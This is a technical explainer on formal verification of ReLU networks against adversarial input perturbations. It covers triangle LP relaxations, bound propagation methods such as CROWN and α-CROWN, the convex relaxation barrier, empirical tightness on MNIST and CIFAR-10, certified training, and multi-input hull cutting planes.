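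A smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on every quantity. The running example shows this with the maximum and minimum of z1 + z2 and the minimum of 2·z1 − a1. Minimums matter because a verifier needs a lower bound l for each neuron in the next layer. The expression 2·z1 − a1 equals |a1|, since 2·max(0, a1) − a1 is a1 when a1 is positive and −a1 when it is negative. A real network can produce the −a1 term with a neuron that is always on, such as ReLU(3 − a1) = 3 − a1.

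| Relaxation, with l = −2 and u = 2 | Upper bound on z1 + z2 | Lower bound on z1 + z2 | Lower bound on 2·z1 − a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval: 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Parallel lines: a/2 ≤ z ≤ (a + 2)/2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Slope 0: 0 ≤ z ≤ (a + 2)/2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope 1: a ≤ z ≤ (a + 2)/2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Triangle LP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| True value | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With parallel lines, the lower bound on z1 + z2 is (a1 + a2)/2, which equals x1 and can be as low as −1. The LP includes z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, so its minimum is 0. For 2·z1 − a1, the parallel line gives the exact lower bound, 2·(a1/2) − a1 = 0. Lines of slope 0 and slope 1 give the lower bounds −a1 and a1, each of which can be as low as −2. The LP includes both z1 ≥ 0 and z1 ≥ a1, so 2·z1 − a1 ≥ |a1| ≥ 0.

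The fast methods therefore have no fixed ranking. Parallel lines beat CROWN in the last column, and even interval bounds beat parallel lines in the middle one. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly get better verification results than the parallel-line methods, but the table shows that this need not hold for every neuron. Only the triangle LP matches or beats the others in every column, as the theorem implies.

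### Backward substitution, step by step

Fast-Lin, CROWN and similar methods compute bounds by backward substitution. They start from the quantity to be bounded and replace the neurons with linear expressions, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces a neuron's output z with its upper line if z has a positive coefficient and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. To get a lower bound, it does the reverse.

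We can show a full calculation on the running network, whose third neuron is z3 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 2.5). We define the wrong class's lead as z3 − 1. Both first-layer neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, so CROWN uses slope 0 for their lower lines.

1. Bound a3 from above. Both z1 and z2 have positive coefficients, so their upper edges replace them: a3 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 + (a2 + 2)/2 − 2.5.
2. Replace a1 with x1 + x2 and a2 with x1 − x2. This leaves a3 ≤ x1 − 0.5, which is at most 0.5, so u = 0.5.
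3. Bound a3 from below, using z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. This gives l = −2.5.
4. Write the third neuron's upper edge from these bounds: z3 ≤ 0.5(a3 + 2.5)/3 = (a3 + 2.5)/6.
5. Bound the lead. Since a3 + 2.5 = z1 + z2, the lead is at most (z1 + z2)/6 − 1. Replacing z1 and z2 as in steps 1 and 2 gives (x1 + 2)/6 − 1, which is at most −0.5.

The bound is below zero, so the network is verified. This is also the value that the triangle LPs gave for the same lead.

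The last step is easy when the inputs lie in a box. The largest value of a linear function over the ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here the value at the centre is −2/3, ε is 1 and the only coefficient is 1/6, so the maximum is again −0.5.

The verifier needs bounds for each layer before it can draw that layer's lines, and computing them takes a pass back through all earlier layers. Salman and colleagues therefore give a running time quadratic in the number of layers. Interval bounds are computed from the previous layer alone, which avoids the full pass but gives a3 the looser interval from −2.5 to 1.5.

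Tjandraatmadja and colleagues explain that substitution amounts to Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard way to remove variables from a system of linear inequalities. When each neuron has one upper and one lower line, the sign of its coefficient determines which line limits the optimum, so substitution finds the exact optimum of the LP defined by those lines. That LP is a relaxation of the triangle LP, because its lower line follows from the triangle's constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Any looseness beyond that of the triangle LP therefore comes from the lines rather than the substitution.

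### The lower slope as a dual variable

Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) derives the dual of the triangle LP and shows that it can be written as another deep network, which runs from the output back to the input. The dual has one variable for each inequality of each triangle. One pass through the backward network sets all these variables, which is the same calculation as the greedy method in LP-GREEDY.

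The slope of the lower line has a direct meaning in this dual. Take α times the inequality z ≥ a and 1 − α times the inequality z ≥ 0, for some α between 0 and 1. Their sum is

z ≥ α·a.

Every slope α from 0 to 1 therefore gives a valid lower line, and the choice of α divides the weight between the triangle's two lower edges. Salman and colleagues show that Wong and Kolter's method becomes Fast-Lin when α = u/(u − l) and CROWN when it uses CROWN's slopes.

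Choosing the best α can recover the tightness that a fixed rule loses. For 2·z1 − a1, the line z1 ≥ α·a1 gives a lower bound of (2α − 1)a1, whose smallest value over [−2, 2] is −2·|2α − 1|. This value is −2 at α = 0 or 1 and 0 at α = 1/2, which matches the LP bound.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as variables and optimize them with projected gradient steps on a GPU, clipping each slope to the range from 0 to 1. The method later became known as α-CROWN. Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, so the optimizer can stop at any time. They point out, citing Salman and colleagues, that the best slopes give exactly the LP's optimum if both methods use the same pre-activation bounds. In the terms of Chiu and colleagues, optimizing the slopes removes the functional loss over the box but leaves the geometric loss.

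### Why the dual offers no escape

The methods compared so far replace the ReLU with a convex region. Dvijotham and colleagues had instead kept the true constraint z = max(0, a) and taken the Lagrangian dual of the original, nonconvex problem. A Lagrangian dual drops the equations that link the variables and, for each one, adds to the objective a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails. Any choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the true maximum, and solving the dual means finding the choice that gives the lowest bound. Since this approach doesn't use the triangle, it might be expected to avoid the triangle LP's loss and give a tighter bound.

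Salman and colleagues prove two theorems that rule this out. Both compare problems that use the same l and u.

The relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. For a ReLU network, this follows from ordinary LP duality. The theorem extends the result to activations whose best relaxation has curved edges, provided that the lower and upper limits on z have bounded slopes (a finite Lipschitz constant) on [l, u].

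The usual proof of such results needs Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a tiny network. If a neuron's weights are all zero and its constant is −1, its pre-activation a is always −1. If the verifier has only the loose bounds l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle narrows to a single point at a = −1, so no value of z lies strictly inside it. Their proof instead changes the constraints slightly and shows that the optimum can worsen only in proportion to the change.

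**The dual of the original problem equals the dual of the best layer-by-layer relaxation.** This theorem requires layers to be non-interactive, meaning that no two outputs of a layer's activation function share an input. ReLU layers meet this condition because each output depends on one pre-activation. Max pooling meets it only if the windows don't overlap, since overlapping windows share inputs. Dvijotham and colleagues had already covered the ReLU case.

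Once the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian splits into separate problems. Each neuron's problem is to maximize a linear function of a and z over the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the hull of this graph is the triangle. Replacing the original constraint with the triangle therefore doesn't change the maximum for any choice of multipliers, so the best bounds are also equal.

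The two-neuron example confirms this. To maximize z1 + z2, let m1 and m2 be the multipliers on the equations a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2. The multipliers on the two ReLU constraints must equal 1, because otherwise z1 or z2 could grow without limit. What remains is the maximum of

[ReLU(a1) − m1·a1] + [ReLU(a2) − m2·a2] + m1(x1 + x2) + m2(x1 − x2),

where a1 and a2 now range independently over [−2, 2]. With m1 = m2 = 1/2, each bracket equals |a|/2 and so has a maximum of 1. The remaining terms add up to x1, whose maximum is also 1. The bound is therefore 3, and no other multipliers give a lower one. This equals the triangle LP's optimum, although the calculation used the exact ReLU throughout. The true maximum is 2.

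Together the theorems show that, for fixed l and u, the triangle LP, its dual, and the dual of the unrelaxed problem have the same optimal value. Dual methods may still be faster, but they cannot be tighter than the LP for the same pre-activation bounds, and the induction then shows that they cannot be tighter than LP-ALL either. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier and measured its gap from the exact value in practice.

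### The bounds fed to the LP

The LP covers another method if its bound is at least as tight as that method's. The LP is not necessarily faster, and it does not include every feature of the verifiers it covers, such as Neurify's branch-and-bound search or the handling of floating-point rounding in DeepZ and DeepPoly.

The claim also depends on where the LP's pre-activation bounds come from. An LP that uses a method's own l and u is at least as tight as that method, because the triangle is the tightest convex region for those intervals. LP-ALL is at least as tight as all the covered methods. An LP with loose bounds is not guaranteed to be as tight as a method that computes tighter ones.

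The third neuron gives an example. With interval bounds on a3, the exact final LP bounded the lead z3 − 1 by 0.125 and could not verify the network. Backward substitution uses weaker lines but computes a better interval for a3, which lowers the bound to −0.5.

Xu and colleagues found that optimized slopes can give tighter bounds than even an LP whose bounds come from CROWN-style propagation. This happens in a variant of the running example where a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation a4 = 2·z1 − a1 and the wrong class's lead is z4 − a4 − 0.5. Since a4 equals |a1|, it is never negative, so z4 = a4 and the true lead is always −0.5.

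With slope 0 for the first neuron, propagation gives l = −2 and u = 2 for a4, so the neuron looks unstable and its upper edge is z4 ≤ (a4 + 2)/2. An exact LP over these triangles shows that a4 cannot be below 0, but the triangle for z4 stays fixed. It still allows z4 = 1 at a4 = 0, so the LP's bound on the lead is 0.5 and the answer is "unknown". With α = 1/2, propagation gives l = 0. The neuron is then stable, so z4 = a4 and the bound on the lead is −0.5. LP-ALL also gets −0.5, because it computes l = 0 with its own LP.

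α-CROWN makes this improvement during the optimization. The slopes in early layers affect the intervals in later layers, and the gradient of the final bound includes that effect. An LP solver has to keep l and u fixed, because making them variables would make the upper edge nonlinear.

Xu and colleagues plotted the bounds from 200 steps of such an optimization against two LP bounds. An LP built from the initial intervals was much tighter than propagation with heuristic slopes, but the optimized slopes soon gave a tighter bound than that LP. An LP built from the optimized intervals was slightly tighter still. They say their bounding step takes one or two orders of magnitude less computation than an LP.

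LP-ALL is still at least as tight as α-CROWN, because the induction applies to α-CROWN with any slopes. But α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the LP that people usually solve. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this is why the α,β-CROWN team did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds. Where mixed-integer programs ran fast enough, the team used them to compute exact bounds for as many neurons as time allowed, and used α-CROWN for the rest.

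Propagation with optimized slopes also stops matching the LP once a verifier splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. The split adds a constraint such as a ≥ 0. The LP can use this constraint, but plain propagation only uses the split to make that neuron linear. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) restores the equivalence with the LP by adding a multiplier for each split constraint.

Dathathri and colleagues describe their baseline as the LP relaxation from Ehlers's paper. That description specifies the three inequalities but not the version of the method. The theorem guarantees that the baseline was at least as tight as all six methods in their list only if the baseline was LP-ALL.

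### Information from later layers

The induction also requires that the bounds on a layer depend only on the layers before it and hold for every allowed input. This was not true of Planet, because its bounding LPs also included the conditions for a violation.

This can be enough to get a tighter bound than LP-ALL. In the original two-neuron example, the wrong class's lead is z1 + z2 − 2.5, and LP-ALL's upper bound on it is 0.5. If we consider only inputs that might violate the property, then z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5. The triangles give z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Since x2 is between −1 and 1, the lower bound on both pre-activations rises from −2 to −0.5.

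With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the new upper edges are z1 ≤ 0.8(a1 + 0.5) and z2 ≤ 0.8(a2 + 0.5). Adding them gives z1 + z2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts the requirement of at least 2.5, so no violating input exists and the network is robust. The relaxation still uses only one triangle per neuron, without splitting any neuron into cases. It succeeds where LP-ALL fails because the bounds no longer have to hold for inputs already known to be harmless.

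### What the authors leave out

Salman and colleagues set several kinds of verifier outside their framework:

- SDP relaxations, which can take account of interactions between neurons in the same layer.
- Joint relaxations of a ReLU and the weighted sum that feeds it.
- Exact verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet, and hybrids that combine relaxations with a search.
- Methods based on local Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network's output can change near a given input.
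- Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and certifies the result with high probability rather than with certainty.

They do not claim that these alternatives are better overall, since each trades off speed and accuracy differently. Their list of covered methods includes only those they knew of in 2019. A newer verifier is subject to the barrier only if it satisfies the premises.

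The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of one variable, and "one neuron at a time" is only shorthand for that condition. The joint relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also relaxes one neuron at a time, but it can pass the barrier because its limits on z depend on all the inputs to the neuron. The covered methods first combine those inputs into the single number a.

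## How tight the best triangle-based linear program is in practice

LP-ALL is at least as tight as every method that relaxes neurons one at a time, but the theorem doesn't establish how close LP-ALL comes to the true worst case. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used their 22 CPU-years of computation to measure this, and found that LP-ALL was far from exact for networks trained without verification in mind. If it had been nearly exact, faster and more accurate methods of the same kind would have been enough to verify most networks.

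The two experiments used networks trained in three ways. Normal training used the ordinary loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training used examples found by PGD. LP-based training minimized a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's dual bound, which directly rewarded networks for being easy to verify with that bound. One experiment measured how many test images each method could certify at a fixed ε. The other measured the largest ε that each method could certify for individual images.

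### Robust error on MNIST

A network's robust error is 100% minus its true robust accuracy. PGD bounds it from below and a verifier bounds it from above. Salman and colleagues also ran a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit, which can either prove an image robust or find an adversarial example. Images still undecided at the limit leave a gap between the solver's lower and upper bounds on robust error.

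The rows below come from networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. All figures are percentages of the MNIST test set.

| Training | ε | Error on clean images | PGD lower bound | Mixed-integer bounds | LP-ALL upper bound | LP-GREEDY upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
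| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| LP-based | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 (exact) | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| LP-based | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 (exact) | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the mixed-integer solver proved 65.63% of the 10,000 test images robust, while LP-ALL proved 38.41%. LP-ALL therefore failed to certify at least 2,700 robust images. The solver ran out of time on another 18% of the images, so LP-ALL overstated the robust error by between 27 and 45 percentage points, depending on how many of those images are robust.

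By solving the LPs exactly, LP-ALL certified about a third more images on this network than the greedy method did. Salman and colleagues call the improvement insignificant because the greedy bound was 55 points above the PGD bound, and LP-ALL removed less than a fifth of that difference.

Another test used an adversarially trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, the mixed-integer solver bounded its robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%, while LP-ALL's upper bound was 60.14%. Pre-activation bounds in a first hidden layer are exact, so this looseness came from the triangles alone, not from errors building up between layers.

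The two rows for normal training describe the same network at two radii. When ε increased from 0.02 to 0.03, the error under PGD rose from about 10% to 20%, while LP-ALL's bound rose from 26% to 66%. A larger ball widens each neuron's interval [l, u], which makes more neurons unstable and the existing triangles taller. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues still described this as a weakness of LP-based verifiers. They wrote that case splitting and extra constraints can tighten the bounds a lot at small radii, but usually help less as the radius grows and the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly.

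The results were very different for the networks with LP-based training. At ε = 0.1, LP-ALL's bound was less than 3 points above the exact robust error, and even the greedy bound was less than 4 points above. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL's bound was within a third of a point of the exact value, while the greedy bound was 7 points too high. This is LP-ALL's best result in the table, but the network misclassifies 39% of unmodified digits. Salman and colleagues say that tightness is less useful in this range.

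### The largest radius that can be certified

The first experiment used only MNIST and fully connected networks with at most 500 hidden neurons. The second added CIFAR-10, convolutional networks and networks with nine hidden layers. For each image, a binary search found the largest ε that each version of the LP could certify, and another found the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. The image's minimum adversarial distortion, the radius of the largest ball around it that contains no adversarial example, lies between the two. LP-ALL took so much computation that Salman and colleagues used only ten images from each dataset.

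Here are the mean radii for a small convolutional network on both datasets and for the deepest, widest fully connected network:

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD radius ÷ LP-ALL radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | LP-based | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
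| Nine layers of 500, MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.4 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | LP-based | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

Salman and colleagues summarize the PGD radius on MNIST as 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for normally and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks with LP-based training. For CIFAR-10 they give a range of 1.5 to 2 times for all networks, but their mean radii give a slightly wider range, from about 1.4 to 2.4 times for LP-ALL.

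LP-based training gave the smallest gap for every MNIST architecture for which it was reported, but it had no consistent advantage on CIFAR-10. For the small convolutional network in the table, the adversarially trained version had the smallest gap on CIFAR-10. The results cover ten images per dataset, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real difference between the datasets.

Small differences between the LP versions mean little in this experiment, because the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius to save computation. The LP-ALL radius of 0.1608 in the table is exactly 5% above the greedy radius, so it may reflect a single step of the search. For one untrained CIFAR-10 network, the mean LP-LAST radius was below the greedy radius, which an exact search could not produce because LP-LAST is never looser than the greedy method.

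This experiment used no exact solver, so part of each ratio could be due to PGD missing adversarial examples. The first experiment suggests this part is small. On the four networks whose robust error the mixed-integer solver determined exactly, PGD's estimate was 1 to 2.6 percentage points too low. Those were all small networks with LP-based training, though, and PGD may do worse on others.

Salman and colleagues repeated the search on untrained, randomly initialized networks. The PGD radius was again mostly about two to three times the certified radius, so ordinary training doesn't create the gap. The triangle LP is loose by default, and making it tight takes a particular kind of training.

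### Why the training method matters so much

The LP is exact when every neuron is stable, and all its error comes from unstable neurons. LP-based training penalizes this error because a looser bound raises the loss. Training can lower the loss by moving pre-activations away from zero, so that fewer neurons switch on or off within the ball.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, reported how often neurons switched in two MNIST networks. Both had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One had LP-based training, and the other had been trained with a penalty on a bound on its gradient. At ε = 0.1, they compared the two on the same 1,000 test images:

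| Training | Hidden neurons that switch for a typical image | Error under PGD | Images the LP failed to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Gradient penalty | 75% | 15% | 97% |

The second network was slightly more robust to the attack, but the LP could certify almost none of that robustness. Because the network has only one hidden layer, LP-ALL would have done no better. Two networks are too few to establish how looseness depends on the number of unstable neurons, and these two also differ in other ways. But the result fits the mechanism and suggests that the LP's bound can stay fairly tight with a fair number of unstable neurons. About 100 of them switched in the first network, and the LP's bound was still only 4 points above PGD's.

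Stable neurons also make exact verification easier, since they need no integer variables. In Salman and colleagues' robust-error experiment, the solver finished within its one-hour limit on the networks with LP-based training, but not on the normally and adversarially trained ones.

At ε = 0.1 on the two-layer MNIST network, LP-based training made the network more robust than adversarial training did, as well as easier to verify. The LP-trained network's exact robust error was 14.45%, while the adversarially trained network's was at least 16.25%. Its error on clean images was slightly higher, at 4.09% instead of 3.33%. The robustness advantage may not hold for larger networks. Dathathri and colleagues' adversarially trained convolutional network was more accurate under attack than their small LP-trained network was on clean images.

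### Training with bounds that are loose

Salman and colleagues suggest that, despite the convex relaxation barrier, a loose relaxation may be good enough when the goal is to produce a certified network rather than to certify an existing one, because training can adapt the network to the relaxation. They cite interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains on the crudest bounds and, when carefully tuned, had reached state-of-the-art verified accuracy by 2018. They still expected tighter estimates to improve results in every case.

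For training, that expectation has held only in part. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) discuss the paradox of certified training: networks trained on tighter bounds often end up with lower certified accuracy than networks trained on interval bounds. Earlier work attributed this to the shape of the loss. Tighter relaxations such as DeepPoly can make the loss jump as the weights change, and they give it more bad local minima.

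Balauca and colleagues illustrate the jump with a single neuron whose output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the weight to be trained. The pre-activation ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. When w is at or just below zero, DeepPoly uses a lower line of slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on the output. When w is just above zero, it switches to slope 1, and the lower bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w crosses zero, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. The interval bound has no such jump. An optimizer that starts at w = 0.5 and tries to minimize the DeepPoly bound follows the gradient towards zero, steps across, and lands where the bound is constant at 1 and the gradient is zero.

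Their remedy is to smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. They tested this on a small convolutional network and then certified every trained network with the same complete verifier, so a loose training bound could not count against a network at the end. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, smoothed loss |
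|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

With ordinary gradients, intervals did best every time. With smoothing, DeepPoly did better at the two smaller radii but not at the larger ones. Balauca and colleagues think large radii probably need the stronger regularization that loose bounds impose. They also trained a still smaller network with α-CROWN, whose optimized slopes can match the triangle LP for given pre-activation bounds. Certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 was 85.15%, against 85.00% for DeepPoly with the same smoothing. This is a weak test of what the full LP could do in training, because they allowed only one step of slope optimization.

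A version of the smoothing that needs less compute worked on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34% certified accuracy with DeepPoly, against 56.36% for a leading method that combines interval bounds with adversarial training. But the interval-based method reached 63.24% on a network with 17.2 million parameters, which would have taken too much compute to train with DeepPoly. A looser relaxation can therefore achieve higher certified accuracy overall because it allows a larger network, even when a tighter one does better at a given network size.

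*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that interval bounds were still the usual choice for training in February 2026. The leading methods now combine the interval bound with the result of an attack, in a proportion that can be tuned from pure adversarial training to pure interval training, and they leave the final proof to branch and bound. De Palma further improved the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy by training such a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, without tightening the relaxation used in training.

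This progress does not help with networks already trained in another way. De Palma writes that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite years of better relaxations and GPU-based branch and bound. Certified training also still lowers accuracy, and the best certifiably robust networks have a worse trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy than networks trained only against attacks.

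Training also cannot remove the triangle relaxation's error completely. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies which functions a ReLU network can compute so that a given relaxation finds the exact output range for every box of inputs. Under the triangle relaxation, such a network exists for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, but not for some simple functions of two inputs, such as max(x, y).

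The obvious network for max(x, y) computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y each lie in [0, 1], the pre-activation x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper edge is (x − y + 1)/2. The LP then bounds the output by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for max(x, y) also has a loose LP bound on at least one input box.

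A certified classifier only needs bounds below zero on small balls around real images, not exact bounds on every box, so the theorem is compatible with the good results of LP-based training. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations could still produce better networks if the optimization problems can be solved. Because the limit applies to every relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, they also call for more work on relaxations that handle several neurons together.

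## Tighter linear relaxations and case splitting

The convex relaxation barrier applies to the triangle relaxation, not to linear programming in general. An LP may contain any linear inequality that holds for every allowed input, including inequalities that link a neuron's output to several other variables. In the two-neuron example, adding two such inequalities per neuron lowers the bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2. A verifier can also keep the triangles and split the problem into cases. The strongest current tool combines these additional inequalities with case splitting.

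### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle relates z only to the weighted sum a, not to the individual inputs. At x = (1, 0), the first neuron's triangle allowed an output of 1.5 because the point (a, z) = (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of the points the neuron actually produces at inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The same weighted average of those inputs is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0). Both inputs give x1 + x2 = 1, so no constraint on a and z alone can separate them.

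Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead relax the whole function z = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the vector of inputs to the neuron and each x_i ranges from L_i to U_i. Their relaxation, the multi-input hull, is the convex hull of all the pairs (x, z) that satisfy this equation. It is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron over these input ranges.

The hull keeps the two lower limits, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ w·x + b, and improves the upper one. Two quantities for each input make the new inequalities easier to read:

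- c_i = |w_i|(U_i − L_i) is the most that input i can change the pre-activation a.
- t_i is the input's position in its range, from 0 at the end where w_i·x_i is smallest to 1 at the other end.

The pre-activation is then l when every t_i is 0, u when every t_i is 1, and l + Σ c_i·t_i in general. Now take a set I of inputs and one more input h, such that the c_i in I add up to at most u but adding c_h takes the total above u. In other words, if all inputs start at their high ends, moving those in I to their low ends leaves a at zero or above, and moving h as well turns the neuron off. For every such pair (I, h),

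z ≤ Σ c_i·t_i + (u − Σ c_i)·t_h, with both sums over the inputs in I.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that for an unstable neuron these inequalities, together with the two lower limits and the box, describe the hull exactly.

Each inequality holds on the whole box if it holds at the corners, where every t_i is 0 or 1, because the ReLU of a linear function is convex in x and the right-hand side is linear. At a corner where the neuron is off, z = 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms. At a corner where it is on, z equals u minus the sum of c_i over the inputs at their low ends. If h is at its high end, the right-hand side subtracts only the c_i of the low inputs in I, so it is at least as large as z. If h is at its low end, z is at most u − c_h minus the sum of c_i over the low inputs in I. Since u − c_h is less than the sum of c_i over all of I, the right-hand side is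 larger than z.

In the same notation, the triangle's upper edge, u(a − l)/(u − l), equals u times the weighted average of all the t_i, with the c_i as weights. Each new inequality in the hull also gives an upper bound of u times a weighted average of t_i, but the average includes only the inputs in I and part of the weight of h. The tightest of these bounds uses the inputs with the smallest t_i, so it is never looser than the triangle's.

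In the running example, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) has c1 = c2 = 2 and u = 2. The set I can contain either input, and nothing is left over for h. This gives

z1 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 + x2).

For z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the low end of the second input is x2 = 1, so

z2 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 − x2).

Adding z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives the exact bound z1 + z2 ≤ 2. The wrong class's lead, z1 + z2 − 2.5, is therefore at most −0.5, so the LP verifies the network without splitting any neuron into cases.

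The improvement can be much larger for neurons with more inputs. Suppose a neuron adds an even number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0. The triangle allows an output of n/2, while the multi-input hull allows only 0. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove in general that the difference can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

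The full list of inequalities can be too long to write down. For the same neuron, it has one inequality for every way of choosing half of the inputs, which is 252 inequalities for 10 inputs and about 10²⁹ for 100.

### Finding the inequalities that matter

An LP solver can start without these inequalities and add them as cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every solution of the original problem satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. It solves the LP, adds a violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again.

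For a given point, the most violated inequality is the one with the smallest right-hand side, and a greedy rule finds it. The rule adds inputs to I in order of t_i until the next input, h, would take the total of the c_i above u. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, but the rule only needs to find where the running total passes u, which Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show takes linear time. In theory, the ellipsoid algorithm can therefore solve the LP with every neuron's full hull in polynomial time.

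Ross Anderson, Joey Huchette and colleagues had already derived the same hull through mixed-integer programming. Their encoding of a ReLU relaxes to the multi-input hull instead of the triangle that the standard encoding gives, but it needs one extra variable per neuron. The explicit inequalities have the advantage that bound propagation can use them too.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle LP for each pre-activation bound, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and repeats this three times. FastC2V uses no LP solver:

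1. Start with DeepPoly's upper and lower lines and substitute backwards to get a bound and the input that attains it.
2. Run forwards from that input, using the same lines to fill in the neuron values.
3. At each neuron, find the tightest multi-input inequality at those values. If they violate it, make it the neuron's new upper line.
4. Substitute backwards again and keep the better bound.

On the two-neuron example, the first backward pass gives x1 + 2, whose maximum is 3, at x1 = 1 and any x2. If the algorithm picks x2 = 0, both neurons equal 1.5, the new upper lines are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, and the second pass gives 2. If it picks x2 = 1, the first round changes only the second neuron's line and the bound stays at 3, so the algorithm needs another round to reach 2. FastC2V runs only one round, so it may not find the best lines.

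Deeper in the network, the hull is taken over a box defined only by the range of each output in the previous layer, so the u in its inequalities is the interval bound. A triangle whose u is computed by an LP may therefore exclude points that the hull allows. OptC2V keeps both sets of constraints.

### How many more images the hull verifies

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested each of seven networks on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those it misclassified. The name 6x100 means six layers of 100 neurons each. The last column gives the number of images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could verify more than that.

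| Network and ε | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100, 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100, 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200, 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200, 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
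| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

The LP in this experiment computed every pre-activation bound by solving further LPs, so it was essentially LP-ALL. FastC2V verified more images than this LP on six of the seven networks, which no method limited by the convex relaxation barrier could do. It was also much faster, taking 8.7 seconds per image on 6x100, against 50.5 for the LP, and 57 seconds on 9x200, against 47 minutes.

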